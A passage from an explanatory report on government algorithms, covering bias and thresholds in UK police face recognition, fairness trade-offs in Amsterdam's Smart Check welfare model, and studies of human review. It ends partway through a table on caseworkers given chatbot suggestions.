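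At 0.60, with the relaxed setting, the system wrongly matched seven people. Four were Asian, three were Black and none were white, although white volunteers made 45% of the walks. Mansfield classes this imbalance as not statistically significant. If ethnicity made no difference, though, there would be only about a 1.5% chance that all seven would be non-white. This isn't proof of bias, because it is easy to find a striking comparison after seeing the results, but seven people are also far too few to show that the system errs equally often across ethnic groups.

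### Searches of the national police database

Police also use face matching after a crime, to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, for example from a security camera, with the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office published that December, tested the Cognitec software used for these searches.

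NPL reused pictures of 401 of the 2022 volunteers, along with about 180,000 custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photographs were in this test database and 3,914 for people whose photographs were not. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But without a threshold, it also returns its best candidates when the suspect isn't in the database, and all of them are wrong.

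| Threshold | Right person found | Searches with a false match | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

The last three columns cover searches for people who weren't in the database. At 0.80, a search with a Black woman's picture was about 100 times as likely to return a false match as one with a white woman's. The ratio is imprecise because the rate for white women is so close to zero, but the gap is not in doubt. For Black men the rate was 0.4%, so comparing only ethnic groups would have hidden how much worse the software did for Black women.

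The person a false match can harm is someone in the database whose face resembles the suspect's, usually someone from the same demographic group. The police may then treat that person as a suspect.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches in this test, but a different gap appeared. The software found 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects. An agency's definition of fairness partly determines which gap matters more. The second gap seems easier to accept, because a false match can send police to an innocent person's home, while a missed match leaves investigators to find the suspect some other way.

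NPL's rates don't transfer directly to police work. Its pictures were mostly sharp and well framed, unlike many from security cameras. The police database also holds more than 19 million photographs, about 100 times as many as the test database. If false matches grow in proportion, the 0.2% rate at a threshold of 0.85 would become about 20%. By this rough estimate, a threshold that works well in a test can be much too loose for the real database.

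### How police raised the threshold and lowered it again

Police chiefs knew about the unequal errors more than a year before the public did. According to police documents described by Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the chiefs learned in September 2024 that NPL had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias.

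Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the order the following month. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In its documents, the council acknowledged that raising the threshold had reduced the impact of bias, but described "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

Losing three quarters of the searches that give a result is a serious setback for a detective with no other lead. But the figure includes both right and wrong matches, so it doesn't show how much useful information the police lost. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false match and lost about 8% of the correct ones. If the same were true of police pictures, most of the lost leads would have been wrong. However, police pictures are probably worse than those in the test,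 so the loss of correct matches may have been much larger.

The police could have measured this before reversing the order. They could have run the pictures from a few hundred closed cases, in which they had identified the suspect by other means, at both thresholds and counted the correct and false matches for each group. They could also have kept the higher threshold as the default and let a senior officer approve a lower one for a murder or a kidnapping.

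The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. The Home Office says trained officers review every result before anyone acts on it. NPL didn't test that review, so its results don't show how many false matches the officers catch. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but it is unknown how many people they questioned by mistake. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's face recognition, asked whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases".

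Oversight bodies had no chance to object in 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The APCC, the association of elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

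### The proportionality test

Someone has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each correct one. When a British public body interferes with a right such as privacy, courts can assess its decision with a four-part proportionality test. The following questions apply that test to the street cameras in the worked example.

1. **Legitimate aim.** Is the purpose important enough to justify limiting a right? Finding people wanted for violent crimes clearly is.
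2. **Suitability.** Does the measure help to achieve the aim? Both thresholds do, because they find eight or nine of the ten people. Cameras in a place where nobody on the list ever goes would not.
3. **Necessity.** Would something less intrusive work about as well? The strict threshold finds eight people instead of nine with a tenth of the false alarms, so the police would have to explain why the ninth person matters so much. They would also have to consider a shorter list or an ordinary visit to a suspect's home.
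4. **Fair balance.** Do the benefits outweigh the harm to the people affected? This depends on what the wanted people may do next, how officers treat the people they stop by mistake, and whether the mistakes fall mostly on one group.

The test doesn't set a specific threshold, and two reasonable judges could choose different ones. Its main use is to make an agency justify each step. The police chiefs' reversal, for example, had a legitimate aim, and looser searches may well have helped to achieve it. The weak point is necessity, because the drop from 56% to 14% doesn't show that the stricter setting was too strict to be useful.

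### The Bridges judgment of 2020

Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged South Wales Police after its cameras scanned crowds in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. In 2019 the lower court accepted that scanning a face interferes with the right to private life, even if the system deletes the data almost immediately, because the software extracts unique information that identifies a person. But it found the interference proportionate and ruled for the police. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) summarises the ruling as finding that any effect on Bridges would have been very limited, since the system kept no data about him and showed none to an officer.

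The Court of Appeal agreed about proportionality in 2020 but still ruled against the police. The force's policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference wasn't "in accordance with the law". A court considers that requirement before proportionality, and if the rules are too vague, it doesn't need to weigh benefits against harms.

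The court also found that South Wales Police had failed in its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work affects people of different races and sexes. The force had never checked, directly or through an independent tester, whether the software had an unacceptable racial or sex bias. The court did not find that the software was biased, but it held that the manufacturer's wish to keep the details confidential did not excuse the force's failure to check.

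NPL's 2022 test supplied the kind of evidence that the court had found missing. But the equality duty is mostly about process. It requires a public body to give proper thought to bias, not to remove all of it. A force that tests its software, finds unequal errors and gives written reasons for continuing to use it might satisfy this duty, though it could still face a discrimination claim. The duty would therefore have required the police chiefs to take NPL's findings seriously in 2024, but it wouldn't necessarily have required them to keep the higher threshold.

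Bridges also has limited value as a precedent about false alarms, because the cameras never wrongly matched the claimant. The court weighed the effect of being scanned for a fraction of a second, which is much smaller than the effect of being questioned in the street.

### UK rulings and plans since Bridges

Police stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who tries to keep young people out of violence, after a false alarm in February 2024. Cameras near London Bridge station had matched him to his brother, who was on a police watchlist. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He said the stop lasted 30 minutes.

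A stricter threshold can't prevent every mistake between relatives. NPL's volunteers included identical twins, whose pictures scored as high against each other as two pictures of the same person often do. Fraternal twins scored no higher than strangers. Thompson would have benefited more from a procedural guardrail, such as a rule that officers release a person once they doubt the match, unless they have another reason to hold them.

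Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Metropolitan Police to court. The police paid Thompson to settle the claim about the stop, and rewrote their policy. The remaining claim was that the new policy still gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras. In April 2026, Holgate and Farbey ruled that the policy was clear enough to be lawful.

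The ruling doesn't establish that the cameras are proportionate, because Thompson and Carlo chose not to argue that point. The judges also declined to consider permanent cameras or a link to ordinary security cameras, which they regarded as speculative. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also sees significant questions that the narrow challenge left unanswered, including who should control the threshold. The lower court in Bridges thought it neither necessary nor practical for the legal framework to set the software's sensitivity, so the police largely choose it themselves.

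The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026) sets out the government's plans to legislate. Independent testers will have to check police systems for bias by age, sex and race, and a new watchdog will be able to seek a court order against a force that breaks the rules. The law will also require police to use face recognition proportionately, and only when officers believe that wanted people could be in the area.

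That last condition should raise the base rate, but its wording is weak because a wanted person "could" be in central London on any day of the year. Requiring specific information that someone on the list is likely to come would reduce the share of alarms that are false much more, but it would also rule out many deployments that now lead to arrests.

The Home Office also plans to give police a new algorithm for database searches from 2027, and describes it as proven to be "without bias". No test can prove this, and NPL's, with a few hundred volunteers, can only show that any remaining difference is too small to detect in a sample of that size. Even a small difference can affect many people when forces run tens of thousands of searches a year.

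In mid-November, Parliament was still waiting for the bill. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomed the plans but asked how necessity and proportionality would be measured and whether the new watchdog would have enough money. A useful answer would include a published threshold for each kind of search and a duty to tell the watchdog before changing it. If that duty had existed in 2024, someone outside the police would have learned of the police chiefs' reversal within weeks.

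### Mobile Fortify

US immigration agents use their face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, on people they have already stopped, so its errors have different consequences from a street camera's. When a street camera misses a match, the passer-by walks on. When the app returns the wrong person, an agent may believe that a citizen is someone with a deportation order. If it finds nobody, the agent may treat the missing record as suspicious, though it proves nothing.

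No detection rate, false-match rate or threshold for the app appears to be public. The White House rules for high-impact AI require a test before deployment but don't require the agency to publish it.

The closest published evidence comes from Mansfield's 2022 British study, which also tested searches with phone pictures of the kind that South Wales officers take. The software ranked the right person first in all of the about 1,140 searches of the long custody list. A threshold of 0.66 would have rejected every wrong candidate except an identical twin and lost only five correct matches, mostly because of reflections in glasses. These results show that phone searches can be very accurate, but they don't establish Mobile Fortify's accuracy, because they come from clear pictures of cooperative people and a database of 178,000 photographs.

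The number of photographs searched matters as much here as it does for the British police. If each comparison has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match and the app searches 100 million photographs, about one in ten searches for a person who isn't in the records would return somebody else. Homeland Security could measure the real rate by photographing volunteers outdoors with agents' phones and searching the full records twice, first with each volunteer's own photographs included and then without them.

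FedScoop describes the app as one of the department's most controversial high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that without the required practices, agencies have no way to check how well their riskiest tools perform. The department missed the April 2026 deadline during a partial government shutdown. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution didn't accept the shutdown as an excuse, since officials had known the date for a year.

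A more basic dispute is over how much weight a match should carry. In 2025 Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told the committee that agents could treat a match as definitive, even if the person had a birth certificate showing US citizenship. If that is how agents work, a stricter threshold would reduce mistakes, but people who were misidentified would still have no way to correct the error on the spot. Treating a match as a lead that documents or fingerprints can overturn would protect people from errors at any threshold.

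### Whether some uses should be barred at any accuracy

All this arithmetic assumes that security and rights can be traded against each other. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, supports that approach and asks for proportionate, evidence-based rules that depend on the context. Parliament would set general safeguards, with more detailed regulations for particular uses. The appeal of such rules is that police could use a loose threshold for an hour to find an abducted child, and a strict one, or no cameras at all, to find shoplifters.

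The opposing view is that some of the harm does not come from errors. If police pointed a perfect system at a demonstration, they could learn the name of everyone there whose photograph they held. People who expect this may stay at home, and a more accurate system would give them more reason to. Carlo, who organises protests, raised this concern in court. The commissioner for biometrics, William Webster, also says these technologies conflict directly with freedom of expression and peaceful assembly, though he favours regulation over a ban.

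Even correct matches can burden people who have committed no new offence. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions, according to the Home Office. Some readers will think the other 79 stops were worthwhile, but a better threshold would not have prevented them, because the software had identified the right people.

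Agencies may also weigh the two sides unfairly. The police chiefs who lowered the database threshold were answering to police forces that wanted more leads, and nobody involved in the decision represented the Black women whose photographs would come up by mistake. A ban leaves less room for such pressure, but few laws contain a complete one. The EU's AI Act prohibits police from identifying people in public places in real time, except for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent attack and locating suspects in serious crimes. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable".

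Many British critics ask for less than a permanent ban. Big Brother Watch wants the Metropolitan Police to stop using the cameras until Parliament legislates. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups sent the Home Office a joint list of the minimum protections they want in the new law.

The two views apply best to different harms, and an agency can tell which applies by asking whether the harm would remain if the software never made a mistake. Wrongful stops and unequal false matches would disappear, so testing, a well-chosen threshold and the proportionality test are the right tools for them. But a record of who attended a peaceful protest would still be harmful even if every match were correct, so a legislature should decide, based on the purpose, whether to allow that use at all. Supporters of a ban should openly accept that if police can't use the cameras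 at protests, they may miss a wanted rapist who joins the march.

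## Checking that the system treats groups fairly

The tests of police face matching compared error rates between groups. Equal error rates are one reasonable definition of fairness, but a system can be fair by one definition and plainly unfair by another, so an agency has to choose a definition before it can test for fairness.

### Three measures that conflict

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to choose which applications to investigate. Some applications are faulty and the rest are sound. For each group of applicants, the office can calculate:

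- flagging rate = all flags ÷ all applications
- false-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all sound applications
- missed-case rate = missed cases ÷ all faulty applications
- precision = correct flags ÷ all flags

Equal flagging rates mean that the office investigates the same share of every group. Equal error rates mean that a sound application is equally likely to be investigated (a false alarm) whatever the applicant's group, and a faulty one is equally likely to be missed. Equal precision means that a flag is equally likely to be right for every group.

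Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people apply. In both groups, the model detects 70% of faulty applications and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones.

| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty applications | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 140 | 70 |
| False alarms | 80 | 90 |
| Flagging rate | 22% | 16% |
| Precision | 64% | 44% |

The error rates are the same for younger and older people, but both groups have grounds for complaint. Younger people face more investigations, and most flags against older people are wrong.

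The cause is the base rate, as it was with the street cameras. The earlier formula for correct alarms per false alarm was an approximation for rare cases. The exact version is:

precision ÷ (1 − precision) = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate]

The ratio of true positives to false positives is 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 for younger applicants and about 0.11 × 7 = 0.78 for older ones. Since the factor of 7 is the same for both groups, precision can be equal only if the base rates are equal.

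Improving one measure makes another worse. To reach 64% precision for older applicants and still detect 70% of their faulty applications, the office would have to cut false alarms in that group from 90 to 40. Older people with sound applications would then have a 4.4% chance of a false alarm, compared with 10% for younger people. The office could instead equalise the flagging rates by flagging 60 more older people. But only 30 faulty applications from older people remain undetected, so at least half of the new flags would be false alarms.

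Two papers established the general result. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can't mean the same thing in every group and also be equally accurate on average across groups, both for true cases and for everyone else, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Chouldechova (2017) derived a version of the formula above in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, while studying scores that predict whether defendants will reoffend. The conflict is small when base rates are close. Better engineering can also shrink it, but can't remove it while the model still makes mistakes.

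### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam ran into this problem with Smart Check, a model for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). At the time, caseworkers passed suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted the model to take over the first screening, flag fewer people and find a larger share of real problems. It hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

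The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", which roughly adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. Applications that scored above 0.56 received further checks.

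The city gave the model most of the procedural guardrails that earlier Dutch systems had lacked. It assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the government's public entry for the system, one employee had to confirm each flag, a second investigated, and a third made the decision. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, adds that staff worked through a six-question checklist so that they wouldn't simply follow the score. Applicants could opt out of the model, but none did.

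The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, told the city to stop in March 2022. The council argued that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of age, according to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform. The developers dropped age and some other variables but continued with the project. Changing the variables could not resolve the council's main objection, which was to having the model at all.

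### The bias that changed direction

In 2022 the city ran the model on about eleven months of past applications. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

How bad this looks depends on the measure. The table shows the original model's figures, taken from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an independent analysis by journalists. The city gave them its code and summary results.

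| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False alarms as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False alarms as a share of sound applications | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False alarms as a share of flags | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

These figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. With base rates that far apart, the measures were bound to give conflicting results.

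The city chose to equalise false alarms as a share of the whole group, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. This measure is also practical, because the city needs to check only the flagged applications to calculate it. But it depends on the group's base rate as well as the model's behaviour. In the example with younger and older applicants, it would be 8% for one group and 9% for the other, even though sound applications in both groups were equally likely to be flagged.

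To reduce the bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose investigators had found problems with 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western ones. If each problem case counts as 0.83 of a case for the non-Western group and 1.25 for the Western group, and these weights are swapped for cases without problems, then problem cases make up 50% of the weighted total in both groups. The model is then less likely to learn to treat characteristics associated with nationality as warning signs.

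The reweighting nearly closed the gap on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in precision grew, and so did the disadvantage for full-time parents, a group the city hadn't checked. Weerts (2026), in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a report for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, warns that such corrections usually ignore what caused the difference. If caseworkers had been harsher on migrants, reweighting would roughly compensate. If migrants made more mistakes because the forms were in difficult Dutch, reweighting would teach the model to overlook those mistakes, and clearer forms would have been the better remedy.

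The live pilot ran from April to August 2023. The model assessed 1,582 applications and flagged 408, about one in four. Caseworkers had previously flagged around 7%, though the figures aren't strictly comparable, because staff still screened the 408 before any investigation. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, so the model greatly overestimated how often ordinary applications had problems. A higher threshold would have corrected for this overestimate.

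The bias had reversed, which was harder to explain. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The correction may have gone too far, or the applicants of 2023 may have differed from those of 2021. Chance may also have played a part. If 245 of the 408 flags were wrong and half the applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean about 135 women and 110 men were wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve.

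Accounts of the model's usefulness conflict. According to Çapkurt, the city's evaluation found that the model selected applications more effectively than caseworkers did. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased while the share that were justified barely changed. It also says the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening. If so, the city could compare the model's results only with those from earlier periods, which makes the positive finding weak evidence. Assigning applications at random to the model or to a caseworker would have given a much clearer answer.

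In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The stated reason was that the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. Team members wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but the city council backed the decision to stop in April 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Whether the design failed or the testing worked

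Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thinks Smart Check shows that fairness can't be engineered. The city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, and the result was still biased. De Zwart had warned that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women worse off, and that nobody might notice. Harm to a subgroup can be hard to detect because few applicants belong to it. Dividing applicants by sex, migration background, parenthood and three age bands gives 24 groups. With 1,582 applications, the average group has 66 people and 17 flags, too few to detect any but a very large difference.

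The opposite reading is that the tests worked. The city found the bias, published what it had done and stopped after one short pilot. Rotterdam, by contrast, told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its own model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the Amsterdam project, objects that stopping wasn't neutral. The city went back to caseworkers, who by its own analysis wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. It promised a report on human bias in the process but has postponed it several times.

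The second reading seems more accurate about the testing, and de Zwart's about the model. The test worked as a guardrail because it led the city to abandon its own half-million-euro project. But the city could have learned the same thing without affecting real applicants, by running the reweighted model on new applications without showing caseworkers the scores. It also demanded certainty that the system was unbiased, a condition that no system or caseworker can meet. Çapkurt points out that bias can never be ruled out with certainty, so the useful question is how much is acceptable.

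### Testing for discrimination without the data to do it

An agency can't compare groups unless it knows who belongs to them. It usually knows applicants' age and sex, but ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation are "special categories" under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which prohibits their use unless an exception applies. There is good reason for the prohibition, as the Dutch tax office's unlawful records of dual nationality showed. But it also means an agency can discriminate by ethnicity without being able to detect it.

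Weerts describes the ways around this under Dutch law as of January 2026. People can give explicit consent, but it must be freely given, and someone who needs a benefit to pay the rent may not feel free to refuse. Those who agree may also differ from those who don't. The GDPR also allows processing for a substantial public interest if national law provides for it, but the Netherlands had no general law that did so for discrimination tests.

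Statistics Netherlands has its own legal authority to hold such data, and agencies can work with it under strict conditions. Auditors used its records to examine checks on student grants. They found that officials had manually selected students with a non-European migration background for home visits six times as often as other students. The records don't include religion or sexual orientation, so they can't be used to detect discrimination on those grounds.

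Some agencies use postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity when they test for bias. This can suggest that a model is biased but can't establish whether it is. If the model flags unusually many people in a district where 40% of residents have a migration background, the extra flags could all fall on the other 60%.

Another approach is to keep the personal data in one place and release only totals. Researchers at the Dutch government's economic policy bureau built the Selectivity Scan, a tool that lets an agency have an algorithm tested through a third party without seeing the sensitive data. In a similar arrangement, Lighthouse Reports designed tests that Amsterdam ran on its own records. Outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the tests. Amsterdam couldn't reproduce its own division of the data into training and test sets, and some results differed from those it had published, though not enough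 to change the conclusions.

EU law has since become more permissive. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended the legal basis for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Under the new Article 4a, developers of high-risk systems may use such data only where strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be adequate, according to the law firm DLA Piper. EU data protection authorities had asked for a narrow scope and strong safeguards, the National Law Review reported. An agency should often be able to show that a final test requires sensitive data, because invented applicants contain only the patterns their designers put in and so can't show how a model treats real applicants. The agency would still do well to store group data separately from case files, bar caseworkers from seeing it,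 and delete it after the test.

Even when an agency knows who belongs to which group, the law limits how it may correct a difference between groups. The simplest correction is to set a separate threshold for each group, for example flagging Dutch applicants who score above 0.56 and others only above 0.60. That makes nationality an explicit factor in the decision, which Dutch equal treatment law prohibits, with exceptions such as preferential measures for disadvantaged groups. Amsterdam used nationality to adjust the training data, but the finished model didn't take it as an input.

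### Labels from past investigations

All these measures also depend on knowing which applications were really faulty. Models learn from labels, the recorded outcomes of past cases, and in fraud detection these exist only for people officials chose to check.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 applicants, and 5% of the applications in each are faulty. Officials check 100 people at random in the north and 300 in the south, and find 5 and 15 faulty applications. A model that treats all unchecked applications as sound will rate southerners as three times as risky. If the office then sends more investigators south, the south will look even riskier in next year's records.

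Smart Check's developers used only investigated cases, which avoids that error. But the model learned from people whom caseworkers already suspected, and copied whatever had made the caseworkers suspicious. The city admitted that the label, "investigation-worthy", was also partly a matter of opinion. Bias in the labels distorts the fairness test as well as the model. If investigators wrongly find fault with migrants, the test counts the model as correct for flagging them, and the model looks fairer than it is.

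The best remedy for selective checking is to investigate a random sample, with every application equally likely to be chosen. This shows how common faults are in each group and how many the model misses. Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, non-binding advice about welfare checks in Rotterdam, recommends combining cases chosen by the model, by experts and at random, so that the model doesn't learn only from cases it flagged itself.

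Random checks mostly burden innocent people. If 3% of applications are faulty, 500 random investigations will find about 15 cases and burden about 485 people whose applications are sound. Fifteen cases are also far too few to compare missed-case rates between groups. Some of the 14 data specialists whom Weerts interviewed in Dutch public and semi-public bodies said that inspectors see little point in checks that will almost certainly find nothing. An agency can reduce the burden by limiting the random check to a review of documents it already holds, with no home visits.

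A random sample doesn't help if the investigators are biased. To address this, the office could remove names and nationalities from the files, have two reviewers label each file separately, and compare their answers. The reviewers could still infer a foreign background from a letter in broken Dutch.

The office may also be able to choose a better label. Weerts describes a US health system's model that predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their need for care. The model gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, because less money had been spent on them. Predicting chronic illness instead made the scores less skewed. A benefits office could predict overpayments above a set amount and ignore missing signatures. This would make the labels more objective, but the model would have fewer cases to learn from.

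### Choosing which measure to protect

The measure should follow from the harm that the agency most wants to prevent, and some measures need more evidence than others.

| Harm to prevent | Measure to equalise | What the agency has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations of people with sound applications | False-alarm rate | The truth about unflagged people too, from a random sample |
| People in need who get no offer of help | Missed-case rate | The same |
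| Flags that officials trust too much for one group | Precision | The outcome of each flagged case |
| Constant checks on one community | Flagging rate | Only who belongs to which group |

For a system like Smart Check, the false-alarm rate seems the best choice, because it describes the risk to an applicant who has done nothing wrong. Precision will then differ between groups, so officials shouldn't treat a flag as evidence against anyone. De Zwart suggested that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply. In that search, the missed-case rate matters most, because a false alarm would do little more than send someone an unnecessary letter.

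The agency should still report the other measures, because they may matter legally. Under Dutch law, being selected for a check is a disadvantage even if it leads to no penalty. A seemingly neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it passes a version of the proportionality test. An agency can fail that test by rejecting a less discriminatory alternative that costs only slightly more or works only slightly less well. No fixed number determines whether a rule is lawful. Software guides often cite an American rule of thumb that one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's, but it has no legal force in the Netherlands and isn't sufficient proof in the United States either.

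How a gap is presented can sway the people who judge it. One of the specialists noted that the gap between flagging rates of 25% and 30% can be described as five percentage points or as 20%. Decision-makers should also see the gap in numbers of people, such as 50 more investigations for every 1,000 applicants.

Several of the specialists said that it shouldn't be their job to weigh such gaps against a system's benefits, but that organisations sometimes leave it to them. In Amsterdam, elected council members learned of Smart Check only in the month its pilot was due to begin. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the city had never set a policy on what counts as bias or when profiling is justified.

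Elected politicians are better placed than data scientists to make that choice, because they have to defend it to the people it affects. Before the developers test anything, the council could vote on which measure to protect, how large a gap it will accept, and whether to compare the model with perfection or with the existing caseworkers. It should first hear from people who receive the benefit, and publish its reasons so that a court can review them. It should also be able to choose no model, which the Participation Council recommended more than a year before the pilot.

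## Releasing the system with human review, appeal and monitoring

After the tests, an official has to decide whether to release a system that the agency knows will make some mistakes. The decision depends partly on the model and partly on whether staff catch its mistakes, whether people can appeal, and whether anyone notices if the system gets worse.

### The release decision

Vought asks the independent reviewer of a US impact assessment to identify concerns or gaps but does not say how. At the benefits office, a good reviewer would start with the raw test results rather than the summary, which the project team wrote. The reviewer could regrade 50 randomly chosen answers, check that the team set its pass marks before it saw the results, and confirm that the version it tested is the one it plans to release. The reviewer can also make some checks without documents, such as ringing the appeals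 line, asking a caseworker to override a decision, and timing a shutdown.

The reviewer still works for the agency, and a junior analyst may hesitate to criticise a project that the agency's head has already announced. The agency can help by having the reviewer report to someone other than the project's sponsor and by filing the reviewer's comments unedited with the signed decision.

Vought encourages agencies to let the official responsible for the programme's results accept the risk. At the benefits office, that would be the head of the benefit rather than the head of IT. This official will have to explain wrong decisions to claimants, but may also be the person who most wants the system launched. It would be better for them to sign an estimate, such as "about 200 wrong decisions in every 10,000", than the words "low risk", which commit them to little. The estimate would include the version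 it applies to and an expiry date.

Legara and colleagues divide an institution's shortcomings into those that block a release, those that limit it to a pilot, and those the agency can track after launch. The table applies this idea to the benefits office and adds test results.

| Finding before release | Decision |
|---|---|
| A test answer contained another claimant's details | No release until engineers fix the cause and testers repeat the test |
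| The office has no clear legal basis for sharing the income data | No release |
| Nobody can switch the system off at a weekend | No release |
| Only two of ten branches have trained reviewers | Pilot in those two branches |
| Claimants take slightly longer to complete a form | Release, and measure the time every month |

### Whether a human reviewer makes a system safe

Courts and legislators often rely on a person to catch a system's mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) recounts that the supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges kept discretion over how to use them. The UK's rules for law enforcement bodies, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), treat a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) by the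 ICO, the UK data protection regulator, cites evidence that organisations apply this idea inconsistently.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much borrowed money to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

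The researchers randomly gave 460 professionals no AI, 474 a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and they followed neither closely. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was still enough to change who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices equally in all three groups, so their review added their own biases without removing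 the AI's.

The stakes were a few euros and the participants were not public officials, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a benefits office. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, which an agency can provide.

Reviewers miss factual errors too. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits on 45 multiple-choice questions about food stamps. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question, and the researchers chose which suggestions would be wrong. The table shows the share of correct answers on the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion.

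| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
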